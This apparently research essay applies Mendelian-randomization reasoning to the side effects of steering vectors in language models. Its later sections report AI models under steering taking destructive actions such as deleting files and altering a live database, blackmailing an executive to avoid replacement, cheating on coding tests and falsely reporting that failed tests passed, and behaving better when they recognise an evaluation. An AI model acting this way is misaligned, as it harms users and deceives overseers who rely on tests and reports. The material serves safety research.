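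#### What the published entries allow

The paper prints only the nine strongest side effects from the Gemma-3-4B matrix, without standard errors. Only the minimal-answer vector has printed values for both initiative and example generation. It lowers them by 0.90 and 0.92 respectively, so the ratio estimate is 1.02, or about one extra point of example generation per extra point of initiative. Swapping exposure and outcome gives 0.98, so this vector's effects are equally compatible with initiative causing example generation and with the reverse.

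The initiative vector raises example generation by 0.91, but the list leaves out each vector's effect on its own behaviour. The two vectors would agree exactly if the initiative vector raised initiative by 0.89.

The vector for clear policy explanation raises initiative by 1.09 and step-by-step teaching by 0.92, and lowers punchiness by 0.89. Taking initiative as the exposure gives ratio estimates of 0.84 for teaching and −0.82 for punchiness. These two estimates concern different outcomes, so they can't be compared with each other. Q requires at least two vectors for the same pair of behaviours, and the MR-Egger intercept requires at least three to have a standard error. The missing data are the rest of the two columns, the vectors' effects on their own behaviours, and the standard errors. Ong and colleagues say they release the full matrices with the paper, which should supply most of these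 data.

### The same target, different methods

Ong and colleagues made all their vectors the same way. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured fewer behaviours but compared five steering methods. Three add a vector to the activations, and two remove a direction from them. The researchers used these methods in three small models to suppress refusals and to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of social bias. They then looked for changes across 18 data sets, grouped into nine areas of safety.

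Their summary measure, entanglement, is the typical size of the changes outside the target area:

Entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Social behaviours such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) suffered most, with declines of up to 76%, whereas reasoning hardly changed. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another. The summary squares the changes, which removes their signs, so the genetic tests would require the individual changes.

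One result comes close to a test with two instruments. Siu and colleagues used two methods to steer Llama-3.1-8B against extrinsic hallucination (making claims that neither the prompt nor the training data supports). CAA used a difference of means from multiple-choice prompts, and PCA used the direction along which the activations varied most. Both improved accuracy on the target by roughly half, but PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination (contradicting the text in the prompt), while CAA increased it.

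The two ratio estimates therefore have opposite signs. If reducing extrinsic hallucination had a single effect on intrinsic hallucination, both vectors should have moved intrinsic hallucination in the same direction. Unless one of the changes is due to chance, either at least one vector also affects intrinsic hallucination by a second route, or the two vectors reduce extrinsic hallucination in different ways. Siu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion and call their analysis purely descriptive.

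PCA changed every token at layer 14, while CAA changed only the tokens after the instruction, at layer 16. These differences make the methods harder to compare cleanly for deployment, but they help in testing the exclusion restriction.

### Political answers in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early study of the same problem. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, directions in the model's activations that an automated method had found and labelled by the texts that activate them. At moderate doses the model kept its general abilities, but several features had unexpected effects. A feature labelled as awareness of gender bias raised the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%.

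Three of the features have published effects on both abortion and immigration answers. The ratio estimates below are a new calculation that uses anti-abortion answers as the exposure and anti-immigration answers as the outcome, and treats all reported changes as percentage points.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers | Ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-life | +50 | +21.6 | 0.43 |
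| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | −25 | 0.53 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 | 1.33 |

With equal standard errors, the IVW estimate is 0.53. Q would be significant if the standard errors were below about 6 points, but Anthropic does not report them. The neutrality feature stands out. It raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, so it may have a second route, which is to push the model toward an even split on any topic. However, Anthropic steered two political neutrality features, and the two figures may not come from the same one. The left-wing feature has a different problem, because it reduced anti-immigration answers almost to zero and could not have reduced them much further.

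The study also tested prompts that told the model what to believe, with results reported in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024). Compared with a prompt to generally support abortion rights, a prompt to generally oppose abortion raised anti-abortion answers by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35, a ratio of 0.50. The corresponding immigration prompts raised anti-immigration answers by 48 points and anti-abortion answers by 22, so the ratio from immigration to abortion was 0.47. A shared conservative or liberal outlook explains both results more simply than a separate causal effect in each direction.

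The more extreme abortion prompts fit this explanation less well. Their ratio was only 0.14, mainly because the model gave anti-immigration answers 41% of the time when told to strongly support abortion rights, compared with 16% when told to generally support them. A liberal outlook should have made such answers rarer, so the stronger prompt must also have changed something else.

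## Personality vectors: does removing the overlap remove the side effects?

If a steering vector has side effects because it contains more than its target trait, an obvious remedy is to subtract the rest. Researchers have tried this on vectors for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious and moody).

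### Subtracting one trait from another

Orthogonalisation makes two vectors perpendicular by subtracting from one its projection on the other:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

Here u is the other trait's vector, scaled to length one, and v · u measures the overlap. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found a cosine similarity of 0.68 between their vectors for extraversion and openness. In two dimensions, if openness is (1, 0), an extraversion vector with that overlap is (0.68, 0.73). The subtraction gives

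(0.68, 0.73) − 0.68 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.73)

The new vector has no openness component, but it is 27% shorter. Scaling it back to length one restores the dose, but it still points 43° away from the original extraversion vector.

With five traits, the result depends on the procedure. A greedy method leaves the first vector unchanged and subtracts from each later vector its overlap with the earlier ones. A symmetric method rotates every vector as little as possible. In the example, it would rotate both vectors by about 21°, so each would have a cosine of 0.93 with its original.

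The same kind of subtraction did not remove the second habit in Hahm and colleagues' invented characters.

### Perpendicular vectors still changed the other traits

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, ran the most direct test. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B with the original vectors and with five modified sets. Three of these sets were fully perpendicular, including a greedy and a symmetric one. The other two removed only the largest overlaps, or half of them. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the difference between steering toward a trait and steering away from it in Llama, so the largest possible value is 4:

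| Vector | Effect on its own trait: original | Symmetric | Largest side effect: original | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | +2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | +2.8 (conscientiousness) | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
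| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

On average, the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. The side effects remained about as large as the intended effects.

The greedy vectors did somewhat better than the symmetric ones, although Bhandari and colleagues dismiss them because two of the five changed their own trait in the wrong direction in Llama. Reversing the sign of the dose easily fixes this. Across all 20 pairs of different traits in Llama, the published side effects average 1.6 points for the greedy vectors and 2.2 for the symmetric ones, with nearly equal effects on the target traits. The angles between vectors can't explain the difference, because the vectors within each set are perfectly perpendicular to one another.

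The study is probably very small. Nearly all the published shifts are multiples of 1/10 for the openness vector, 1/9 for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and 1/8 for extraversion and neuroticism. These denominators match the number of questions about each trait in the standard 44-item questionnaire. The researchers therefore seem to have tested each vector only on the questions about its own trait, and to have had one judge score the same eight to ten answers for all five traits. A side effect of 3 points is too large to be chance, but a reduction of 0.2 could be. The judge may also have given pleasant answers good marks on every trait, which would make the traits look more connected than they are.

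It is unclear how much orthogonalising weakens steering. In 2025, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues wrote that strict orthogonality substantially reduced steering strength, but gave no figures. The 2026 results show almost no drop for the symmetric vectors. The procedure may matter, since the symmetric vectors had cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 with their originals, while at least one greedy vector had a cosine of only 0.63.

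The 2026 study instead reports a loss of fluency. When the model was steered toward extraversion, for example, it scored 3.8 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.9 in the 2025 paper. Fluency for openness also fell about as far when the researchers removed only part of the overlap, so another difference between the two papers may be responsible.

### Studies that report independent traits

The personality vectors in *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also overlap, with a cosine of 0.75 between calm and dependable and 0.64 between outgoing and careless. The paper seems to contradict the results above because it describes traits as approximately orthogonal directions that researchers can add and subtract like ordinary vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) accordingly contrasts it with the work of Bhandari and colleagues.

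Feng and colleagues measured behaviour, but only for a few combinations of traits. In one test, they steered Qwen2.5-7B with a fixed dose of an outgoingness vector and a varying dose of a compassion vector. Agreeableness rose by 13 points out of 100 and extraversion by 2. The compassion vector had little room to have an effect, because the model already scored 91 for compassion without steering. In another test, a nervousness vector raised nervousness by 84 points and carelessness by 15.

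The side effect on carelessness was 18% as large as the intended effect. For a similar pair of traits in Llama, the symmetric neuroticism vector lowered conscientiousness 77% as much as it raised neuroticism. The two studies used different models, prompts and scales, so it's hard to say how much of the gap between 18% and 77% is real. Even the *PERSONA* vectors had side effects outside personality. The unsteered model complied with 25.3% of harmful requests, compared with 29.8% when steered to be inventive and 20.5% when steered to prefer routine.

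*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to prevent interference between personality vectors. The method fits a vector for one trait, then fits each further vector on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. Each new vector should then still work when the others are active. In a test on Llama-3-8B, the target was high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism, with the other two traits neutral. A judge's scores for the steered model came close to this profile.

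That result is useful, but vectors with side effects can still produce a target profile. Hoppe and colleagues tuned the dose for each trait, and well-chosen doses can make side effects cancel. A new calculation with the symmetric Llama vectors illustrates this. The extraversion vector changes extraversion by 3.00 and neuroticism by −2.50, and the neuroticism vector changes them by −1.63 and 3.25. If the effects add, combining the extraversion vector at 57% strength with the neuroticism vector at 44% would raise extraversion by one point and leave neuroticism unchanged. Tuning doses may be more practical than orthogonalisation because it uses measured behaviour, but it corrects only the traits that are measured.

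*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) reports little overlap between Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The directions were fitted by regression to the trait scores of 406 fictional characters. This may reduce overlap, because regression picks out what best predicts a score, whereas a difference of means does not. In the main behavioural test, the model chose among statements about extraversion, so the test could not reveal side effects on other traits.

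### Why a right angle is not enough

A vector's effect depends on what later layers do to it. In the two-dimensional example, if later layers turn a change of (x, y) into a change in openness of x + 0.5y, the original extraversion vector, (0.68, 0.73), would raise openness by 1.05. The orthogonalised vector, (0, 0.73), would still raise openness by 0.37, although it is perpendicular to the openness vector.

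In the notation of Ong and colleagues' forecast, the side effect is r · Wv, where W carries the vector v to a later layer and r converts the result into a behaviour score. The side effect disappears if v is perpendicular to Wᵀr, which may point in a different direction from the openness steering vector. This is also one reason cosine similarity predicted side effects poorly across the 67 behaviours.

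Steering can also change which tokens a model attends to. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, in *Don't Lose Focus*, argue that steering harms reasoning largely because it shifts attention away from important tokens. Their method restricts the vector so that attention to a small set of these tokens stays the same. Cheng and colleagues found that steering toward refusal works almost as well with attention frozen. If both results hold more generally, freezing attention could remove some side effects while barely weakening the intended effect, because those side effects would act through attention and the intended effect mostly would not.

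Some traits may also be causally linked inside the model. In a sample of 94 people described in *ActTraitBench* (2026), extraversion correlated at −0.44 with neuroticism and 0.39 with conscientiousness. A model trained on human writing could learn that sociable people are less anxious. Raising extraversion would then lower neuroticism through vertical pleiotropy, and a cleaner extraversion vector would have the same side effect. But human correlations can't explain every side effect, since the symmetric conscientiousness vector lowers extraversion by 1.1 points in Llama even though the two traits are positively correlated in people.

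### Different vectors with the same effect on the target

If two different vectors change a trait equally, behaviour alone can't show which of them represents it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a proof of this for small doses. They approximate the change in the model's output as

change in output ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

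J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Since v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly and that such a v₀ exists. Because J changes with the prompt, Jv₀ must also be zero on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't prove that real models have such a direction. From activations on 200 prompts, they estimate that around 90% of the activation space is unused, but 200 prompts can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so most of the space would look unused in any model.

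Vectors that are equivalent in this strict sense produce identical outputs, and therefore identical side effects. Matching only on the target is much easier, and it allows the side effects to differ. Suppose t converts a change in output into a change in the target trait's score. Then v₀ only has to satisfy t · Jv₀ = 0. On any one prompt, this single condition on 4,096 numbers leaves 4,095 dimensions of possible additions, most of which could change other behaviours.

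Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments suggest that this happens in practice. Across five traits in two models, adding a random perpendicular unit vector to v barely changed the target score (by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average). Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v changed the model's scores for possible next tokens by 54% to 105% as much as v itself had. The two tests used additions of different lengths, so they don't prove that any single addition preserved the target score while changing the next-token scores.

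They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors along the direction in which activations varied most. The two kinds had similar effects on the target scores, even for sentiment in Llama, where they pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54). Perhaps neither vector changed sentiment much in that case, which is a reason to check relevance before using such vectors as instruments.

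### Which vectors count as separate instruments

Vectors with the same effect on the target but different side effects are useful for the sensitivity tests of Mendelian randomization, because a difference in their effects on a behaviour Y would reveal a route to Y that bypasses the target.

Near copies can't provide this check. If v reaches Y by a second route, v + v₀ normally does too, because it still contains all of v. This can happen even when the two vectors have a low cosine. Adding a perpendicular vector three times as long as v gives a new vector whose cosine with v is only 0.32, but the second route remains. It is safer to build the vectors from different texts and by different methods, and comparing their effects on many other behaviours can show whether they really differ.

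The symmetric vectors in Llama differ enough for Cochran's Q to detect a problem. A new calculation shows this, with extraversion as the exposure and agreeableness as the outcome. It leaves out the agreeableness vector, which targets the outcome directly. The ratio estimates are 0.90 for the openness vector, 0.42 for extraversion, 1.92 for neuroticism and −2.31 for conscientiousness, and the IVW estimate is 0.64. Q would be significant with any standard error below about 1.4 points, and a standard error of 1.4 would be very large for a score that can change by at most 4.

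The conscientiousness vector contributes most of the disagreement, because it makes the model less extraverted but more agreeable. These vectors therefore can't affect the agreeableness score only through extraversion, unless "extraversion" means different things for different vectors. Some of the disagreement could still come from the judge.

### Minimising collateral damage

Orthogonalisation protects only the traits that a researcher lists. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect everything the model commonly represents. Their method, COAST, replaces the activation h with a new activation x of the same length that has a chosen alignment with the target direction d. Among all such activations, it looks for the one with the lowest cost:

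cost = average over g of (g · (x − h))²

where g runs over activations from ordinary text. A change is expensive if it lies along directions that ordinary text uses heavily, and cheap if it lies along directions that the model rarely uses.

COAST first rotates h toward d until it reaches the chosen alignment. It then moves the result, x, in small steps that lower the objective while keeping its length and alignment with d fixed. If ordinary activations used every direction equally, these steps would change nothing, and COAST would be the same as the rotation alone, known as Slerp.

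Nguyen and colleagues used COAST to make four models comply with harmful requests, and tested them on six small benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with ordinary vector addition. But Slerp did almost as well. Averaged over all steering strengths, compliance with COAST ranged from 0.7 percentage points lower than with Slerp to 2.1 points higher, and accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points. Most of the improvement over vector addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, and little from the cost formula.

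In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell steadily as the cost rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. These correlations support the formula less than their size suggests, because larger doses both raise the cost and lower accuracy, so almost any measure of dose would show a similar correlation.

The benchmarks also don't measure personality or other traits. COAST might reduce a general disturbance like the one in case C, but it takes the target direction d as given. If d mixes refusal with another trait, COAST will still push the model toward both. A later section describes an attempt to split such a mixed vector.

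### Editing single neurons

A more radical option is to change only a few neurons, the individual units inside a layer, instead of adding a whole vector. Researchers have commonly believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make this approach pointless.

If most neurons instead have one main function, editing well-chosen neurons could avoid the accidental mixtures that a difference of means includes. It would not remove effects that run through the target trait, and a neuron's one function could still be broad. For example, editing a neuron that represents the whole Quanquer character would affect both of his habits.

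Neuron edits can steer personality about as strongly as vectors. In a benchmark that Feng and colleagues ran on Llama-3-8B, an existing neuron-based method averaged 4.72 out of 5 over ten target traits, against 4.80 for their vectors. The benchmark comparison covers only the intended traits. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), which steers with individual features inside a model, also leaves effects on the other traits to future work. To find out whether narrower edits have fewer side effects, researchers would need to make both methods shift the target trait equally and then score the other four traits.

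## Emotion vectors and the claim that calm makes a model reckless

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Anthropic suspects that the emotion makes the model act without stopping to think and therefore overlook the risks. But the same result would appear if the vectors affected deliberation and destructive action separately.

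### The steering experiment

The destructive actions came from Anthropic's internal use of an earlier version of the model as a coding agent. They included deleting files the user had not asked it to delete, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers cut transcripts just before such an action and added a vector at every token as the model continued from there. They recorded how often the continuations contained a thinking block, in which the model reasons before it acts, and how often they contained a destructive command.

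The researchers tried a large set of vectors and found three groups that reliably changed the rate of destructive actions. The effect sizes below are approximate. They come from *Section 4b*, a summary of the card, and are treated here as percentage points.

| Vectors | Examples | Thinking blocks | Destructive commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | peaceful, relaxed | fewer | about 4 points more |
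| Negative emotions | frustration, paranoia | more | about 5–6 points fewer |
| Rigorous personas | perfectionist, cautious, analytical | more | about 5–6 points fewer |

Each figure is the difference between steering toward the vector and steering away from it, so the effects compared with no steering are probably about half as large.

This measure can hide effects that have the same sign whether the model is steered toward a feature or away from it. Anthropic found one such effect in an episode where the model searched a computer's memory for credentials. Steering away from a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped the search, because the model no longer considered it. Steering toward the feature also suppressed the search, because the model called it unsafe and refused.

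The selection of vectors is a bigger problem. Geneticists choose instruments by their effect on the exposure (here, deliberation), but Anthropic singled out vectors by their effect on the outcome. A vector that greatly increased deliberation without reducing destructive actions would be strong evidence against the causal chain, but selecting by outcome would leave it out.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

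The method for making the emotion vectors comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the directions along which activations on neutral text varied most. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the extraction in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same basic phenomena.

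Sofroniew and colleagues then steered Sonnet 4.5 in situations with an incentive to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They used an early version of the model for this scenario because the final one too often identified it as a test. In others, the model had to write code for tests it could pass only by cheating. Doses are fractions of the typical length of an activation.

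| Behaviour | Dose | Away from calm | Toward calm | Away from desperate | Toward desperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (22% unsteered) | 0.05 | 66% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Cheating, one task (30% unsteered) | 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating, seven tasks | 0.1 | about 65% | about 10% | about 5% | about 70% |

Steering toward calm looks very effective as a safety measure here, but it also made the model more sycophantic. Steering away from calm reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. The happy and loving vectors showed the same trade-off.

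The happy and sad vectors both reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is pleasant does not predict its effect. Steering away from nervousness increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. This fits Anthropic's later finding that unpleasant emotions can make a model more careful.

### Two routes to a destructive action

With deliberation as the exposure, the two readings are:

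- Vertical: peaceful vector → less deliberation → destructive action
- Horizontal: peaceful vector → less deliberation, and the same vector → destructive action

Making the model think before every command would cancel the vector's effect if the vertical reading is right, but under the horizontal reading the model would still do the damage after thinking. A mixture of the two is also possible.

Two observations support the vertical reading. Anthropic generally found that deliberation in thinking blocks made destructive actions less likely. The persona vectors also fit the same pattern as the emotion vectors. This agreement is some evidence because researchers built the persona vectors from the answers of models told to act out different personalities, and the emotion vectors from stories.

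They could still share a hidden trait, as the vectors in case D did. Paranoia and perfectionism might both make a model more cautious, and caution could both prompt it to think and stop it from deleting files. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found, for example, that vectors for five supposedly different traits of AI agents all mainly changed how independently the model acted.

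The blackmail experiment favours the horizontal reading, at least for Sonnet 4.5. The prompt made the model reason in a scratchpad before acting, so steering moved the blackmail rate between 0% and 72% without changing whether the model deliberated. Steering could still have affected the rate by changing the content of the deliberation, since the reasoning became frantic when Sofroniew and colleagues steered toward desperation. In the coding task, however, steering toward desperation increased cheating without visible emotion in the transcript.

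Anthropic suggests that deliberation helps by making the model more aware of risks. But features for unsafe or rule-breaking behaviour were often already active when Mythos Preview took such actions. Anthropic reports similar signs of awareness in a later model, Mythos 5, which still sometimes acts destructively. If deliberation helps prevent these actions, it probably has to do more than make the model notice the risk.

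Causation could also run in reverse. A vector that directly makes the model more likely to act immediately would also reduce deliberation, because a model that issues a command immediately does not write a thinking block first.

### Activations before destructive actions

Anthropic also compared activations in transcripts without steering. Positive emotions were more active before destructive commands, while negative emotions and rigour were less active. According to *Section 4b*, the difference for positive emotions grew from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the five actions before the command.

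This makes it less likely that the steering results are only an artefact of pushing the model into an unnatural state. But it does not favour either reading, because the comparison group consisted of harmless responses in which the model stopped to think. An emotion that affected only deliberation would differ between the two groups even if it were unrelated to destructive actions.

It would be better to compare destructive and harmless commands that the model issued without thinking first. If positive emotions were still more active before the destructive commands than before the harmless ones, that would suggest that they affect behaviour by a route that bypasses deliberation. It would not prove this, since an activation can predict a behaviour without causing it. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, for example, a representation of risk calibration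 predicted behaviour well but did not influence it.

### Emotions or situations

The vectors may also be mislabelled. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) contrasts two hypotheses. The first is that the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. The second is that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and that emotion vectors capture part of this representation because people describe situations in emotional language.

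Peiris sees an apparent conflict in the card. Negative emotions protect against destructive actions, yet desperation rises before the model cheats on a task and falls once it finds a shortcut. In one episode, the model failed to prove an unprovable statement and settled on a trivial trick. Its activations for "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose, although the proof was wrong. Peiris thinks the model's situation explains all this more simply, because the model first had no way forward and then found one.

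That is plausible, but the emotional hypothesis can explain these cases too. Frustration and desperation are different emotions and need not have the same effects, and people are often satisfied with wrong answers. Peiris replies that the hypothesis is hard to refute if it can attribute each behaviour to a different emotion.

Peiris therefore proposes using both of Anthropic's main tools, features and emotion vectors, on the same episodes. For two cases in which the model concealed its wrongdoing, Anthropic reported features such as "avoiding suspicion" but no emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while those features were active, monitoring emotions would miss concealment, but this would be weak evidence about what drives destructive actions. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for cheating become active before desperation does. If they did, Peiris would regard desperation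 as a correlate and not a cause, although it could still be a later step in the same causal chain.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, ran an experiment that bears on the question. They made a vector from stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, with no emotional words and no cheating. They then split it into a mood part, which 53 emotion vectors could reproduce, and a task part, which they could not. On an impossible coding task, unsteered Qwen3.6-27B cheated 97% of the time. These are the rates after subtracting different vectors at the same dose:

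| Vector subtracted | Cheating |
|---|---|
| Mood part | 33% |
| Whole vector | 39% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task part | 70% |
| Impossible task | 80% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |

A random vector had no effect. The mood part had a much larger effect than the task part, which seems to support a role for emotions, though the mood part may also contain information about situations, because stories about desperate people also describe desperate situations. The task part had some effect, but the result for nostalgia suggests that this effect was not entirely specific.

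### What the ratio estimates would show

The card groups the vectors by type, but the genetic tests need each vector's effects on deliberation and destructive actions. The following calculation is new. Let d be the share of continuations with a thinking block, p₁ the rate of destructive actions with such a block, and p₀ the rate without one. The overall rate is

(1 − d)p₀ + dp₁

If a vector changes only d, its ratio estimate is

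change in destructive rate / change in d = p₁ − p₀

On the vertical reading, every vector should therefore have roughly the same ratio, which must lie between −1 and 0. To reduce destructive actions by 5 points, a rigour vector would have to increase thinking blocks by at least 5 points. If thinking lowered the destructive rate only from 20% to 10%, the vector would have to increase thinking blocks by 50 points.

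Cochran's Q could test whether the ratios agree across the whole panel, including vectors that had no effect on destructive actions. If they disagreed, the presence of a thinking block alone could not explain the results. The vectors might also affect destructive actions by a second route, or change how well the model thinks. Even if the ratios agreed, a shared trait such as caution could still be responsible.

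An experimenter can check for that by randomly assigning the unsteered model to think or not think, which measures p₁ − p₀ directly. If forced thinking reduced destructive actions by 10 percentage points (−0.1) but the vectors' ratio was −0.5, most of the vectors' effect would need another explanation. But forced thinking may be less careful than spontaneous thinking, so a small gap between the two figures would be weak evidence of another cause.

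The doses should also be moderate, because a strong dose can change the route by which the vector affects behaviour. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted their vector at a moderate dose, Qwen identified the tests as impossible but kept trying honest solutions for longer. At twice that dose, it stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

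### Holding deliberation fixed

A more direct test is to steer the model while keeping its deliberation the same. The simplest version makes the model issue a command without a thinking block. The instrument (the vector) then cannot change the exposure (deliberation), as in the *ALDH2* studies of women who hardly drank. If the peaceful vector still makes the model choose destructive commands over harmless ones, it must act through something other than deliberation. Looking only at continuations in which the model chose not to think would not work, because the vector influences that choice.

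The experimenter can also fix the content of the deliberation. The unsteered model writes a thinking block, and steering begins only after it ends, so different reasoning can't explain any change in the next command. The reverse experiment steers the model while it thinks and switches steering off before it acts. Before acting, the model must reprocess the whole text without steering, because its attention would otherwise draw on stored activations that still contain the vector. If the vertical reading is right, steering only during the thinking block should reproduce most of the original effect, and steering only afterward should remove it.

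However, the written reasoning may not determine the model's answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering along directions that predicted the answer before any reasoning began often flipped the final answer. Steering along perpendicular vectors flipped it less often but still had a noticeable effect.

Researchers can also try to separate the routes statistically. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Gemma 3 27B with a confidence vector on multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. It declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence dose and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence dose. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step:

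total effect = direct effect + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

Each a is the vector's effect on an intermediate step, and each b is that step's effect on declining. Kumaran and colleagues attributed 67.1% of the total to changes in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how readily the model declined at a given confidence.

Other routes account for more than the remaining 6.7%, since the estimated direct effect was −0.32, or 39% of the total effect of −0.82. The shares add up to more than 100% because the model is nonlinear, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure of confidence is also very close to the outcome. It is the change in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, and the model declines whenever declining is the most probable option.

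A thinking block is a more distinct intermediate step. But a mediation analysis of the emotion vectors would have to assume that nothing else, such as caution, affects both whether the model thinks and what it does. Randomly assigning the vectors does not guarantee this, so controlling the thinking directly is safer.

### Does the model use the edit as its own state?

Even if a peaceful vector acts only through deliberation, natural calm might not do the same. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests whether a model uses an edited activation as it would use its own. The researchers trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, then changed part of the state internally without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits. The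 result also changed accordingly when the researchers changed the next move, so the edit had changed the state and not just pushed the model toward an answer.

Ordinary steering did not pass a similar test. In two other models, researcherstested vectors that made the model perform a task, such as translation. The vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in one model and 26 times as long in the other, and they had almost no effect when rescaled to the natural size. In one of the models, three other directions of the same length, including a vector for a different task, worked at least as well as the intended one. The researchers edited only one token at one layer, so the result may not apply to emotion vectors, which Anthropic adds at every token. But Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also used doses about ten times the natural rise before cheating, and they conclude that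 natural variation probably explains only part of the cheating.

The first step would be to repeat the peaceful-vector experiment with a dose no larger than the natural rise before destructive commands. An experimenter could then check whether the effect responds to new information. Suppose a message tells the model that the folder it is about to delete has no backup. A naturally calm model would presumably pause before deleting it. The experimenter could steer the model up to that message, switch steering off, and compare it with a model that a reassuring conversation had put in a similar state. If only the steered model went ahead with the deletion, the vector would have an effect that natural calm does not.

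## Steering against evaluation awareness, and the control vectors that also worked

Developers test language models for harmful behaviour before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. To measure its effect, Anthropic has steered models away from it during tests and counted how often they misbehave. If misbehaviour rises, some of the good behaviour apparently depended on the model recognising the test.

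The instrument here is the steering vector, the exposure is evaluation awareness, and the outcome is misbehaviour:

- Vertical: vector → less awareness → misbehaviour
- Horizontal: vector → less awareness, and the same vector → misbehaviour

The inference requires the vertical reading, in which the vector changes behaviour only by reducing evaluation awareness. If the vector also weakens the model's reasoning or its scruples, a researcher may wrongly conclude that a well-behaved model was performing for the test. Conversely, if the vector leaves most of the awareness in place, a model that does perform for the test can look safe.

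### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) describes 100 honeypot prompts, which offer the model a chance to misbehave without apparent consequences. In one, a compliance scan is about to expose an AI assistant's misconduct, but a maintenance window lets the assistant delete the evidence without leaving a log. Over 80% of the unsteered model's answers mentioned that it was being tested, and none contained misbehaviour.

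The researchers subtracted fourteen vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between two prompts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers chose the doses by trial and error, looking for the largest effects that did not garble the text.

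Every vector made the model remark on tests less often. The highest misbehaviour rate was 8–9%, and most vectors produced 1–5% or none. Ten random features of the same length as the chosen features reduced the remarks by less and produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic takes this as evidence that strong steering does not by itself make the model misbehave. For comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering misbehaved in about 11% of answers.

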